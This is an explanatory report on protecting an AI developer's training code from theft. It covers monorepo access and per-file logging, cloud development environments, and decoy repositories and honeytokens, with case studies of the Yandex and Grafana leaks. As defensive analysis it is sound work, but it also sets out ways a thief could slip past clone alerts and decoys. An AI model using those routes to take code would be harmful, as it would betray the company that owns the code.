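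Google's search ranking code appears to have been in the restricted part. Search Engine Roundtable's *Only A Very Small Group Has Access To The Google Search Algorithms* (2015) reported this, citing a former Google engineer.

Piper also logs every read and write. If somebody commits sensitive data by mistake, administrators can delete the file and check the log to see whether anyone had opened it.

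Google has since become less open with its documents. Employees could originally read nearly all internal documents, and a search programmer could borrow code from Google Maps (Fortune, 2019). In November 2019 Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, argued that the company had outgrown this policy, according to TechCentral, and some employees reacted angrily. BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees* reported that staff could lose their jobs for opening "need to know" documents without permission, even if nobody had labelled the documents that way. The dispute was about documents, so it doesn't show that Google restricted more of its code.

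### Microsoft's claim that its code need not be secret

Microsoft makes a security argument for openness. In 2020 it found malicious software on its systems that had arrived in a product from the American software company SolarWinds. An intruder had also used one of Microsoft's internal accounts to view source code in a number of repositories.

Microsoft (2020) responded that source code is viewable throughout the company, an approach it calls "inner source" because it borrows from open-source software. It said it doesn't rely on keeping its code secret to secure its products, and that it assumes attackers know the code when it plans its security. It concluded that viewing source code "isn't tied to elevation of risk".

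If a product is secure only while outsiders can't read its code, a single leak can ruin its security. A company that expects attackers to read the code has to keep passwords out of it and fix flaws instead of hiding them.

Microsoft's later findings (2021) give the argument some support. The intruder's search terms suggested an attempt to find secrets such as passwords. Microsoft checked the current and past versions of the repositories and reported that they contained no live production credentials. But the lack of credentials didn't stop the intruder from downloading code for parts of Azure, Intune and Exchange.

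Dark Reading's *Microsoft Source Code Exposed* cites a specialist named Williams, who said that many software and security vendors do rely on secrecy to protect their applications.

Even at Microsoft, the argument only covers attackers who read code to find a way into a product. It doesn't cover a rival who wants a training method and can learn it by reading the code. Suppose a thief copies the eight repositories that contain the imaginary company's training recipes. The company can replace every password and fix every flaw the thief might have seen, but it can't stop a rival from using the recipes. Good engineering may make the loss worse, since clear, well-organised code is easier to learn from.

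### Downloading everything, or one file at a time

How easily a company can monitor an open monorepo depends on how the server delivers it. An ordinary Git clone copies the whole repository and leaves one record. Potvin and Levenberg considered Git unsuitable for Google's main repository because copying everything to each machine would have been too slow, and Google would have had to split its code into thousands of repositories.

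Most of Google's developers instead use workspaces stored in Google's own cloud. An engineer sees the entire repository as ordinary folders, but the workspace stores only the files the engineer has changed, on average fewer than ten. According to the version control chapter of Google's later book on software engineering, on the Abseil website, each engineer works on a smaller share of the code as a company grows, so sending everyone a full copy becomes almost entirely waste.

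Microsoft's Git Virtual File System transfers only the files that someone accesses, according to Atlassian's *Git Virtual File System (GVFS)*. Meta built a similar system for its own monorepo, though the details differ.

1. The engineer's machine downloads the names of the files and folders, but not the contents.
2. A program on the machine, such as a text editor, opens a file. The virtual file system checks whether it already has a copy.
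3. If it doesn't, it requests the contents from the server, using the engineer's credential. The server can check the engineer's permission, log the request and send the file.
4. The machine usually keeps the file for a while, so opening it again may not involve the server.

Suppose the imaginary company moves its code into a monorepo of 200,000 files, 3,000 of which belong to the training system. If Ben clones it with ordinary Git, the company gets one record and can't tell whether he wanted the training code. If the server instead delivers files on demand, Ben has to request all 3,000 training files to copy the system, and the server can log each one by name. Taking only the twelve most important files would still leave a log entry for each.

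The server can also enforce a limit. If it allowed anyone outside the training team at most 20 training files a day, Ben would need 150 working days to copy the system. With an ordinary clone, the server cannot stop him partway through.

Git's partial clone falls between the two, and its benefit depends on the settings. A common form leaves out the contents of all files at first, but Git then normally requests the current version of every file in bulk to fill the engineer's folder. The server's log shows the engineer taking all of these files, much as it would for a shallow clone. To get a more useful log, the company has to have engineers use sparse checkout, which limits their folders to the parts they need.

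| Arrangement | What the engineer's machine gets at the start | What the server can log later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | Every file, with its history | Updates only |
| Partial clone | Every current file, but not the contents of old versions | Updates and requests for old versions |
| Partial clone with sparse checkout | The files in the chosen folders | Requests for files in other folders |
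| Virtual file system | Mostly file names | The first request for each file |
| Google's cloud workspace | A view of the files, with no need for a local copy | Reads of individual files |

File-by-file delivery doesn't automatically produce a readable log. Git requests file contents by an identifier computed from those contents, not by the file's name. The company has to match each identifier to a file, and if two folders contain identical files, it can't tell which one the engineer wanted. A thief could also download the whole repository instead of using sparse checkout, so the company would have to block or flag full downloads.

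The log may also include files that nobody read, so an investigator can use it to establish that a machine received a file, but not that the machine's owner looked at it. In *Meta's Sapling source-code management system*, sionescu (2022) quotes another programmer's complaint that two harmless tools, one of them a disk-space viewer, caused Microsoft's virtual file system to download everything. In the server's log, this could look the same as a theft of the whole repository. Cloudflare's *ArtifactFS*, a newer virtual file system, fetches file contents in the background before anyone opens them.

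Logging each file read also produces far more data than logging clones and fetches. If each of the imaginary company's 80,000 daily build jobs reads 500 files, the builds alone generate 40 million lines a day. At a kilobyte per line, that is about 10 terabytes in a working year, compared with 25 gigabytes for clones and fetches. Most of Google's reads also come from its build and test systems. A company could keep the engineers' reads for a year and the builds' reads for a few weeks, though the records of a thief who used a build job would then be deleted sooner.

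A monorepo's size gives it some protection, but less than it seems. Google's repository contained 86 terabytes, which would take about eight days to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. But a thief may want only the current source code. At 40 bytes a line, two billion lines would take up 80 gigabytes, which could be copied over the same connection in about 11 minutes.

### The Yandex leak

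Yandex's monorepo, Arcadia, delivered files on demand, and someone still took a large amount of its code. Anastasia Abrashitova, who runs Arcadia, told Crnjanski in *Yandex’s Head of repository tools on why mono-repo is the way* that it held roughly 10 terabytes. According to a developers' note in the code of ByConity, a database project, Yandex's version control system lets engineers work without downloading the whole repository.

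In January 2023 somebody posted 44.7 gigabytes of Yandex's code on BreachForums, a forum for cybercriminals. Security Affairs reported that the person claimed to have obtained it in July 2022, although the files were dated 24 February 2022. The collection included code for Yandex's search engine, email, maps, taxi and payment services. It had no Git history and almost no trained AI models, according to Candid.Technology.

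Yandex told reporters that a former employee had leaked the code and that nobody had hacked its systems, Techzine reported. Yandex (2023) said that the published fragments were outdated and that some had never been used. It reported finding no evidence of harm to its users' personal information or to the performance of its services.

The code itself was still damaging. Yandex acknowledged that it contained racial slurs and some business partners' contact details, which should have been stored elsewhere. In some cases, taxi drivers' contacts and licence numbers had passed from one taxi company to another. The code also allowed staff to promote products in Yandex's grocery service without marking them as advertisements. Microsoft's argument doesn't cover these harms either, because none of them depends on an attacker finding a way into a product.

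A rival would have found it harder to use the leaked code. BestHub's *What the Yandex Source Code Leak Reveals About Security Risks* cites Grigory Bakunov, a former Yandex administrator, who explained that building the services takes extensive internal tools and expertise. The leak probably fell well short of a working copy of the system.

Yandex said its security service had found the code in public. If the leaker's date is right, this was about six months after the theft, and apparently no alert had led Yandex to it. Yandex didn't explain in its statement how the employee copied the code or whether a log recorded it. Some of Yandex's services are outside Arcadia, so the employee may have copied ordinary Git repositories. But even if all 44.7 gigabytes came from Arcadia, they would be less than 0.5% of it, and an alert for someone copying most of the repository would not have fired.

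The leaker said the collection lacked Yandex's anti-spam rules. Their absence would be evidence that segmentation worked if Yandex had restricted access to them, but the leaker may have left them out.

### How much does open code help engineers?

Most of the evidence on productivity comes from people describing systems they chose or built. In *Development in a monorepository*, Razetdinov recalls that to fix a shared library, Yandex's engineers used to publish a new version, update each service that used it and run the tests, then start again when they found another error. In a monorepo, an engineer can make the whole change in one commit. But he also says that when one team's change to shared code breaks another team's service, it isn't clear who is responsible.

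Meta's engineers decided against splitting their repository because they would have lost simple dependency management and the ability to make broad changes quickly, according to LWN's *Meta's Sapling source-code management system*. The essay *Advantages of monorepos* also says that engineers lose time to conflicting versions in other arrangements. *Small Repo, High Quality* (2025) accepts that monorepos reduce integration work but argues that engineers write better code in small repositories, partly because they can enforce stricter rules on a thousand lines than on a million.

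This evidence is weak because, although the accounts explain plausibly how a monorepo saves time, none compares similar teams working with a monorepo and with separate repositories. Google's improvement in garbage collection was measured, but it doesn't show how well the compiler team would have done with separate repositories. Google also spent heavily on search, testing and build tools, which may account for much of the benefit.

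The evidence is weaker still on whether everyone should be able to read sensitive code, because a monorepo and open access are separate choices. A company can let all its engineers read thousands of separate repositories, or keep everything in one Perforce depot and close some folders. Abrashitova told Crnjanski that a monorepo becomes less viable if developers can't read parts of the code, and Potvin and Levenberg say the monorepo model would suit a company poorly if large parts of its code were private. Neither claim shows that closing 1% or 2% of the code does much harm, and Google's own repository suggests that a company can close a small part of its code.

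If closing the training code delays each of the 1,850 excluded engineers by ten minutes a month, the imaginary company loses 3,700 hours a year, roughly the working time of two engineers. If most of them never open that code, it loses almost no time. Before deciding, the company could use its read logs to count how many engineers outside the training team opened training code in the past year, then ask them what they used it for.

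## The case for keeping code off laptops

Code hosts don't record what an engineer does with code on a laptop, and some employees have copied code from company-issued machines. People who want to keep code off laptops argue that theft is easier to stop if the code never reaches a device the engineer controls.

One proposal is a cloud development environment, a company-run remote machine on which an engineer edits and runs code without storing it on a laptop. If Ana, who works on the imaginary company's training system, decides to steal code she cloned years ago, she still has to move it off the remote machine, and the company can block or record that transfer.

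### What happens in a session

Products differ in their details, but a session on Google's Cloud Workstations service can go like this:

1. Ana signs in from her laptop. The company can insist that the laptop belongs to it. Google Cloud's *Help secure the Cloud Workstations API using Chrome Enterprise Premium* shows administrators how to set this rule, after which anyone signing in from another device gets an error message.
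2. The service starts a remote machine for Ana alone. It follows a template that lists the tools, editor extensions and start-up scripts her team uses. Google Cloud says a developer can create and start one in minutes.
3. Ana clones a repository from a menu in the remote editor. The request comes from the company's private network, and the files arrive on the remote disk.
4. She edits, compiles and tests the code there. Her laptop receives either a picture of the remote screen or the text of the files she opens.
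5. After she stops work, the machine shuts down. Her home folder can stay on a disk in the cloud, so she doesn't have to clone everything again the next morning.

### Sending pictures or sending text

A remote desktop sends the laptop a live image of its screen, and the laptop sends back keystrokes and mouse movements, so the laptop doesn't receive the files themselves unless the company allows file transfers. Cloudflare (2026) describes a browser-based remote desktop with separate settings for uploads, downloads and the text clipboard.

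Products made for programmers often send text instead. The remote machine sends the contents of each file the engineer opens, and the laptop displays them in a browser or an ordinary code editor. GitHub Codespaces, GitHub's cloud development environment, works this way. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Why are Cloud Development Environments Spiking in Popularity, Now?*, it runs on VS Code Server, which Microsoft released as open source in 2021.

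Google Cloud says customers can enforce "no source code on local devices" policies, but it also lets engineers connect to their cloud workstations from VS Code on their laptop. The laptop then has no repository on its disk, but it still receives the text of every open file.

| What the laptop receives | Example | What the company still has to block |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of the remote screen | Cloudflare's browser-based remote desktop | File transfers and the clipboard |
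| Text in a browser-based editor | Google Cloud's basic editor | Downloads, copying and printing |
| Text in an editor on the laptop | VS Code connected over SSH | File transfers over the connection that the editor uses |

Administrators can close some of these routes. Coder, which sells software for running cloud development environments, has a browser-only setting that blocks editors on the laptop, as TekanAid (2024) demonstrates. Documentation for an older version, including Coder's *SSH configuration*, describes how to turn off SSH connections and file downloads. Google Cloud's tutorial shows how to set up a Chrome rule that checks each download, blocks any file it recognises as source code and sends an alert. The rule applies only to users with a paid licence.

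Under any of these arrangements, someone who can see code on a screen can still take some of it away.

### Refusing clones from anywhere else

Once every engineer works on a remote machine, the company can set its code host to refuse clones from anywhere else. GitHub's enterprise product, for example, lets an administrator list the network addresses that can access private repositories. If a thief steals Ana's access token and tries to clone the code from a rented server, GitHub will refuse the request.

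An attempt to clone code to a laptop is also good evidence of attempted theft, if the code host records refused requests. A threshold rule raises an alert only after a burst of clones, and a baseline requires a record of what Ana normally reads. When code is kept off laptops, a single request from one is suspicious because no engineer has a reason to make it. The company should still expect false alarms in the first weeks from old laptops that fetch updates automatically.

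If a list of allowed addresses includes the whole office network, any laptop in the office can still clone. When Google moved its employees' virtual desktops to its cloud service, it found a way to identify the machine itself, according to ACM Queue. When a machine first starts, it presents a signed token that proves it belongs to an approved project, and receives a certificate in exchange. Google's internal applications then grant access according to the device and the user, not the network. If a code host required such a certificate, a stolen access token would not work without it.

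The restriction has to cover the code host's website and programming interface as well as Git. Otherwise Ana could open the website on her laptop and download the training code as a zip file. The company also has to make exceptions for build machines and outside services such as security scanners, which connect from another firm's addresses. A thief who breaks into that firm can clone the code from an allowed address.

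Remote machines change the clone counts too. The 500 engineers who get new laptops each year no longer need to clone anything, which removes a common source of false alerts. But if the company deletes each remote machine at night and every engineer clones a dozen repositories in the morning, its 2,000 engineers make 24,000 clones a day, and a threshold of ten would flag every engineer. The company can avoid this by keeping each engineer's disk when it deletes the machine.

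### Watching the way out

Copying after a clone now happens on a machine the company runs. Google Cloud's *Set up security best practices* recommends giving workstations no public network address, so that they can't reach the internet directly. If engineers need certain websites, the company can send their traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that logs each request and can inspect encrypted traffic. Google also recommends recording the workstations' network connections.

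These records are safer outside the workstation than on it. Google's editors run with root access, which gives them full control over the software around them, so an engineer might be able to switch off a monitoring program installed there. Altering the proxy's log would be harder. But that log identifies a machine only by its network address, so an investigator has to check a second log to find out whose workstation had that address at the time.

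Limits on outgoing traffic protect code much less than they protect trained models. Anthropic lists controls on outgoing bandwidth among its measures for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Suppose the imaginary company's model takes up a terabyte, its 3,000 files of training code average 12 kilobytes each, and the company allows 100 megabytes an hour to leave its network. At that rate, copying the model would take more than a year, while copying all 36 megabytes of code would take about 22 minutes.

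A company therefore has to control where traffic goes, which is inconvenient for engineers who use outside websites to read documentation and download software packages. Code could still leave through any permitted site that accepts uploads. Google tried a stricter approach in 2023 with a pilot that removed internet and root access from fewer than 2% of its workstations, according to TechRadar's *Google is making some employees work without the Internet*. The pilot didn't cover laptops, and employees could opt out.

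### Companies that work this way

Google has used remote machines on a large scale for years. By the time ACM Queue published its account, more than a quarter of Google's employees used virtual desktops, and the move to the cloud involved about 20,000 users. The machines sent their logs to a central location, partly so that the company could detect irregular behaviour.

In 2021 Google gave new employees a Chromebook (a simple laptop built around a web browser) and a virtual machine to work on instead of a full laptop and an office desktop, according to sparr in *An impossible first task at Google*. As far as sparr knew, the main purpose was to limit the damage if somebody stole a laptop. This is one former engineer's recollection five years later, and the rule had exceptions, since Google eventually gave sparr a MacBook.

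Other companies moved development to remote machines mainly for convenience. Uber's *Devpod* lists security, better performance and almost no setup as main advantages of the company's remote environment. Slack began a similar project in 2021 to help its engineers write code faster and more consistently.

Running code remotely doesn't necessarily keep it off laptops. Engineers at the payments company Stripe ran their code in the cloud but kept their Git copies on their laptops, partly so they could use any editor they liked, nelhage recalls. This arrangement provides the faster machines but little of the protection against theft.

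No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it keeps all its training code off laptops. Anthropic comes close in some of its work. One of its engineers told Coder (2025) that she was using Coder's software to give colleagues remote environments they could set up with one click, and Dower (2026) writes in *Building for 2026* that Anthropic's engineers run the company's coding agent, Claude Code, on remote machines. But both accounts come from Coder, which sells the software, and neither mentions a ban on local copies. A 2026 Anthropic job advertisement, *Staff Software Engineer, Developer Productivity (Dev Environments)*, refers to a "local and hosted development environment", which suggests that some work still happens on engineers' own machines.

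The Pragmatic Engineer reported in 2026 that OpenAI was bringing in Ona, a company that provides cloud environments for AI agents. In its public statements, OpenAI describes the work as helping business customers use agents and doesn't say where its own engineers keep their code.

RAND's recommendations are also less strict for code than for models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that its earlier framework for protecting model weights keeps them only on servers from the second of five security levels upward. Their own framework still allows technical secrets on laptops at level 3, provided the company manages the encryption and can destroy the keys remotely. That level also bans personal devices and, with few exceptions, USB drives, and it restricts screen captures and the clipboard.

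Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much remote development reduces theft. Google's team measured other results of its move to the cloud, such as a 95% drop in urgent alerts to the staff who maintained the virtual desktops. The Pragmatic Engineer argues that the extra logging can make it easier to notice someone copying large parts of the code, which is plausible, but it gives no figures.

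### What it costs engineers

Typing on a distant machine can feel slow. If the machine is 5,000 kilometres away, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel there and back through optical fibre, excluding processing time. With a remote desktop, the engineer waits at least that long to see each letter. An editor on the laptop that receives the code as text can display each letter at once, so a remote desktop is less pleasant to use, though it gives the laptop less of the code. Companies can reduce the delay by placing machines near their users, as Google does. Large programs may also compile faster on a powerful remote machine than on a laptop, which was part of the appeal for Uber.

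Engineers can't work on a remote machine without a connection. A company can reduce this problem by applying the rule only to sensitive code. The imaginary company's engineers could keep ordinary repositories on their laptops, while the 150 people with access to the 60 training code repositories would have to open those remotely.

Moving only 150 engineers to remote machines would also cost less than moving all 2,000. At an invented price of a dollar an hour, with each engineer using a machine for 2,000 hours a year, the company would pay $300,000 instead of $4 million. Leaving the 150 machines on day and night would raise the $300,000 to about $1.3 million, so automatic shutdown matters. Machines with the specialised processors that AI work needs would cost much more.

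Work with physical devices is harder to move off laptops. sparr's first task at Google required connecting a test phone to a computer by USB. Google had a tool that linked a phone plugged into a Chromebook to a physical desktop elsewhere, but it didn't work with the new virtual machines. sparr spent about four months looking for a solution, and in that time teammates built parts of the project and abandoned others. Engineers who write training code should have this problem less often, because the processors they use are usually in a data centre already.

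### Malicious extensions and stolen sessions

A malicious editor extension, like the one behind the 2026 theft from GitHub, can read the files its editor opens, wherever the editor runs. Critics therefore doubt that moving the editor to a remote machine gives much protection against outsiders.

The usual reply is that an extension on a remote machine can read the code but may be unable to send it anywhere. Dower says Anthropic applies a similar rule to AI agents, never combining proprietary data, internet access and untrusted data in one place. A company can also use its template to control which extensions engineers start with. But if the company allows editors on laptops, an extension there can send the text of open files over the laptop's own internet connection, bypassing the remote machine's proxy.

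A stolen session is harder to defend against. If an intruder takes control of Ana's laptop while she is signed in, the laptop still passes the company's device check. The intruder can then clone every repository she can read. Each request comes from her usual remote machine, so the rule against clones from other places raises no alert. The intruder still has to move the code off the remote machine, and the limits on downloads and outgoing traffic may stop or expose them.

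## The case for decoy repositories and planted credentials

Nobody needs a decoy repository for their work, so there is no need to tell a thief's reads from everyone else's, as there is with a threshold or a baseline. If the imaginary company creates a decoy, every clone of it is worth a phone call, whether the credential belongs to Ben in payments or to Ana on the training team.

Supporters argue that decoys remove most false alerts without any study of what engineers normally read. If curious engineers open decoys ten times a year and a thief opens one once, one alert in eleven is real, compared with one in 5,001 for a detector that wrongly flags 1% of engineers each day. Help Net Security's *Product showcase* (2026), an article promoting decoys from the security company GitGuardian, claims a false positive rate near zero because a planted credential exists only to be stolen. The claim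 is the seller's, and engineers sometimes trigger decoys by accident.

Security teams call the smaller decoys honeytokens or canary tokens. A honeytoken is a planted credential, file or link with no legitimate use, so any use of it raises an alarm.

### How each kind of decoy raises the alarm

A typical honeytoken is a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

1. The company, or a firm such as Thinkst that supplies honeytokens, obtains a real key to an AWS account that holds nothing of value.
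2. An engineer puts the key where a thief might look, such as a settings file in a training repository.
3. A thief copies the repository, finds the key and tries it. Even a request that only asks which account the key belongs to goes to Amazon.
4. The service watching that account sees the request and alerts the company. According to *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, a guide to Thinkst's free tokens, an alert can include the time, the network address and the program that made the request.

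A company can monitor a decoy repository with only the code host's log, as long as the host records reads. On GitHub, the company would raise an alert for any clone, fetch or zip download of the decoy. A company with a monorepo could plant a decoy folder instead, if its host logs reads of individual files.

Some decoy files contact a server when someone uses them. A Word or PDF document can do this when someone opens it. A settings file can contain the address of a nonexistent database, which triggers an alert when a program tries to look it up. A build file can require a library that only the company's server provides, so building the code sends a request to that server.

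The decoy repository gives the earliest warning, because it raises the alarm while the thief is still copying. A planted key does nothing until the thief tries it, which may be weeks later or never. A planted document or build file sends no alert if the thief opens it on a machine with no internet connection. But a planted key or document can still trigger an alert when it is used outside the company, where the code host's log doesn't record the thief's activity.

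### The chance that a thief touches a decoy

Suppose 20 of the imaginary company's 4,000 repositories are decoys, and a thief copies 60 repositories at random. Any one decoy has a 98.5% chance of escaping, so the probability that the thief copies at least one is about

1 − (1 − 60/4,000)^20 = 0.26

The table gives the probability for other thefts and for a second arrangement, in which all 20 decoys have names that suggest training code.

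| What the thief copies | Decoys with ordinary names | Decoys named like training code |
|---|---|---|
| 60 repositories at random | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 400 at random | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3,800 at random | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 12 at random from a search for training code | 0 | 0.98 |
| The 60 real training repositories, known in advance | 0 | 0 |

A decoy's name matters a great deal if the intruder searches before copying, but not if the intruder copies at random. If the decoys' names don't match the search, it returns only the 60 real repositories. If 20 decoys match, it returns 80, and someone who copies a dozen of those will almost certainly take at least one decoy. With only five decoys in the results, the probability would still be 0.65.

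Decoys work even better alongside segmentation. If the company lets only 150 engineers read the real training code but leaves the decoys open to all 2,000, the decoys will probably be the only "training" repositories that an intruder with a randomly chosen account can open.

Decoys are weakest against the employee in the last row, who knows which 60 repositories matter and has no reason to touch anything else. Few employees know all 60, though. Ana works on the 20 that hold cluster software. If she can read the other 40 but can't tell them from the 20 decoys, and copies one a day in random order, she reaches her first decoy on about the third day. Copying slowly doesn't help her avoid detection, because cloning a single decoy is enough to trigger an alert.

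A thief can avoid the decoys by starting from the main training program and following the references in its build instructions to the other code it depends on. The thief will collect the real repositories and skip the decoys, because no real program depends on a decoy. The company could add a reference to a decoy, but then its own builds might fetch the decoy and set off the alarm.

### The planted key at Grafana Labs

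Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, caught an intruder on 26 April 2025 with the "thousands of canary tokens" it had planted across its code and infrastructure (Grafana Labs, *Grafana security update*, 2025).

An intruder exploited a flaw in an automated build workflow on GitHub. Wiz's *Grafana GitHub Action attempted supply chain attack* explains that the intruder forked a Grafana repository, added a command that copied out the workflow's credentials in encrypted form, and deleted the fork to hide the evidence. One of those credentials was a planted AWS key.

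Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) reports that the intruder then ran TruffleHog, a free tool that finds credentials and checks whether they work. When TruffleHog queried Amazon for the planted key's owner, Grafana's security team received an alert in its chat system. The company says it contained the intrusion within minutes and that the alert was its main sign of an intruder. Because it had planted some keys for the whole organization and others in single repositories, it could also see where the intruder had got in.

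Grafana had moved to the paid version of Thinkst's decoy AWS keys. TruffleHog recognises the free keys and reports them as decoys without contacting Amazon, so they would not have triggered an alert.

The alarm was fast, but according to Wiz, the intruder still used the stolen credentials to access four private repositories. Honeytokens were also well suited to this case, because the intruder was collecting credentials and had to test them to learn which ones worked. Help Net Security describes a malware family called Shai-Hulud that behaves the same way, searching a machine's whole disk for credentials and testing whatever it finds. A thief who only wants training code doesn't need to test credentials, so may not trigger a honeytoken.

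Larger decoys date back to at least the 1980s, when Clifford Stoll invented a department at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, complete with reports and forms, to keep an intruder connected long enough for the authorities to trace him. More recently, according to Sify's *The rise and evolution of honeypots in cybersecurity*, the security firm Resecurity spent months preparing a decoy that hackers took, then passed information about them to law enforcement. Neither decoy was source code, but both kept a thief busy longer than a single planted key would.

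### Making fake code from real code

A decoy repository can be empty if it only needs to catch a script that copies everything, but it needs plausible code to fool somebody who looks inside.

Park and Stolfo, in *Software-based Decoy System for Insider Threats* (2012), made decoys by disguising real Java projects. Their program first worked out how the classes, methods and variables in a project referred to each other, so that it could change one without breaking the rest. It then altered the code in four ways:

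- It renamed everything, using words from a chosen theme such as health or finance.
- It reordered methods, rewrote arithmetic and swapped one kind of loop for another.
- It inserted junk code, some of which could never run.
- It changed which methods called which, so the program behaved slightly differently.

The program repeated these steps until the decoy no longer resembled its source. It also produced a series of slightly different versions to give the repository a believable history. The finished decoy was meant to compile and run.

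Each decoy contained three kinds of beacon, which are hidden elements that contact the company's server. Two were in its PDF and web-page documentation. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues had developed this idea for ordinary documents in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*. The third was a library that the thief's computer had to download before it could compile the code.

Park and Stolfo made decoys from 80 open-source projects and compared them with the originals using MOSS, a tool that detects plagiarism in code. After one round of changes, the decoys were less than 50% similar to the originals, and after three rounds they were 0 to 30% similar. Standard measures of complexity, such as the number of methods per class, stayed about the same.

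No programmer took part in these tests. Park and Stolfo expected thieves to accept the decoys as normal code, but a plagiarism tool can't establish that. Lowering similarity may even make the decoys less believable, since an experienced engineer would notice odd names and junk code. Starting from secret code is also risky, because a decoy made from the imaginary company's training recipe would keep some of its functions, and perhaps the idea the company wants to hide.

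### Generating decoys with neural networks and language models

*HoneyCode* (Nguyen, Liebowitz and colleagues, 2021) generated whole repositories from scratch, using three neural networks trained on 3,254 public GitHub repositories, most of them written mainly in Julia. The first network builds the tree of files and folders, the second names them, and the third writes the files' contents one character at a time.

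The network did best at generating the directory tree. It attaches each new file or folder to exactly one parent, so all 160 of its samples were valid trees, compared with 13.6% for an earlier general-purpose method. Its branching patterns were also closer to those of real repositories, with a difference score of 0.011, compared with 0.123 for the earlier method.

The network generated mostly convincing names, such as "README.md" and "runtests.jl", but also "60000 by 1000000 run3". Its code was indented correctly and looked roughly right, but Nguyen and colleagues concede that anyone with basic programming skills would quickly see that it wouldn't compile. They designed it to fool a hurried intruder who isn't a software engineer and sees a few lines in a search result. It would probably not fool an employee stealing training code, who is usually a software engineer.

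Current language models can write code that compiles, which should remove that weakness, but published work on decoys has focused on smaller items. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) tried 210 prompts with four language models, including GPT-4, to produce seven kinds of decoy, among them settings files and logs. It evaluated the prompts on only two kinds, false passwords and robots.txt files.

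*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a method that attaches decoy code to existing code and rewrites it with the repository's own data types and naming conventions. The decoys contain false security flaws meant to waste the effort of AI programs searching for real ones, so they don't detect copying. Adapting a decoy folder to a monorepo in the same way could make it harder to spot.

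Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, applied a similar idea to credentials, though with fixed rules instead of a language model. PHANTOM surrounds a fake key with a company's own service names and web addresses, where a template would use something generic such as "example.com". Weinberg gives each decoy a believability score between 0 and 1:

B = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × fit with the company + 0.2 × realistic randomness + 0.3 × human acceptance

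PHANTOM's 32 decoys averaged 0.778, and 32 made from templates averaged 0.576. Weinberg also reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%.

Those figures are much weaker evidence than they look, because a program rather than a person judged the decoys. It calculated "human acceptance" mainly from how well each decoy fitted the company, and counted a decoy as accepted if its total score reached 0.65. It also rewarded company names and penalised generic ones, which is what PHANTOM was built to change. The figures show that PHANTOM follows its own rules, but not whether a thief would believe the decoys. An AWS key that PHANTOM invents also can't raise an alarm, because it isn't tied to a monitored account. To get an alarm, the company would have to put a real honeytoken in the decoy.

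*Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) provides limited evidence about people, citing a preprint from the security company Horizon3.ai in which human testers took the bait about 37% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each lure, a thief who met three would take at least one with probability 0.75. But the lures were general ones, such as fake files and logins, and a person who recognises one decoy will probably be more careful with the next.

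### Scanners, links and curious colleagues

The company's nightly security scanner and backups would set off all 20 decoy repositories every night. The company should exempt them in the alert rule, requiring both the token and the address to match. If the company instead told the scanner to skip the decoys, anyone who could read the scanner's settings would have a list of them.

Planted web links cause the most false alarms, according to *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, because people click on them, and build machines and search indexers fetch them automatically. Grafana Labs advises caution with honeytokens in public repositories, which outsiders constantly scan for exposed keys. Even so, Tracebit, which sells planted credentials, gives them free to maintainers of public projects and lists Docker and Redis among the first participants.

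False alarms from staff are harder to filter out. Before Grafana announced its honeytokens internally, a handful of employees set some off while exploring. The security team asked each of them why and closed the alerts. According to Grafana, a silent rollout is better for catching insiders but causes more false alarms, while an announced one causes fewer but may warn the thief. As a compromise, the imaginary company could tell everyone that decoys exist but tell only a few people which ones they are.

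An attractive decoy also tempts honest engineers. Somebody searching for a fast data loader may clone a decoy called "fast-data-loader" and waste time trying to make it work. A dull name such as "training-archive-2023" would attract fewer engineers, but perhaps also fewer thieves. *Honeyfile Camouflage* presents two measures of how well a decoy file's name blends in with the names around it, and both performed well on names from GitHub repositories.

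Decoys need upkeep as well. A repository with no commits for two years and no recognisable authors looks abandoned or fake, and a planted key does nothing after somebody deletes it. Since June 2026, GitGuardian has let customers place honeytokens on developers' laptops through their existing device-management software, which replaces any that disappear.

### Thieves who never try the key

Grafana suffered a second and much larger theft a year later. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that malicious code from a Shai-Hulud campaign ran on its build machines on 11 May 2026 and leaked credentials. The company replaced the ones it knew about but missed one. A thief used that credential to clone all of Grafana's repositories, starting at 13:28 on 14 May. The security team learned of the theft from a ransom demand at 08:30 on 16 May,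 43 hours later.

The review doesn't mention canary tokens, so it is unclear whether the thief took any or tried one. The thief had little need to try one, because the leaked credential already gave access to every repository and the code itself was enough to demand a ransom. A planted key in each repository would have raised an alert only if the thief, or somebody who obtained the code later, tried to use it.

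A decoy repository would have been better suited to detecting this theft. Somebody who clones everything also clones the decoys, so an alert could have reached the security team within minutes or hours of the first download, depending on how soon the thief cloned a decoy. But the thief used an automated account, so an alert rule that ignored such accounts would have missed the theft.

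## Did monitoring stop thieves with stolen credentials?

Grafana Labs learned from a ransom demand in May 2026 that an intruder had cloned all of its repositories. Several other companies have described recent thefts by outsiders in enough detail to compare which credential the thief used, how much code they took and how long they had access. None of these companies has said that it detected the theft by noticing an unusual number of clones.

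Most published cases are failures, but a company that stops a thief after a dozen repositories has little reason to announce it, so these cases don't show that clone alerts never work. They are still good evidence of how fast outsiders copy code and what might have slowed them down.

### Thefts in 2022

In April 2022 GitHub announced that somebody had stolen OAuth tokens that its users had granted to two connected services, Heroku (which runs web applications) and Travis CI (which builds and tests code). According to GitHub, the thief used the tokens to list the organizations each user belonged to, chose targets, listed their private repositories and cloned some of them. The thief copied data from dozens of organizations. Because the thief was selective, they may have cloned too few repositories from any one victim to exceed an alert threshold.

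On 12 April, GitHub noticed somebody using a stolen AWS key on the systems of npm, its service for distributing JavaScript packages. GitHub believed the thief had found the key in npm's private repositories, but the cloning itself hadn't alerted it. The thief had downloaded some of Heroku's own code three days earlier.

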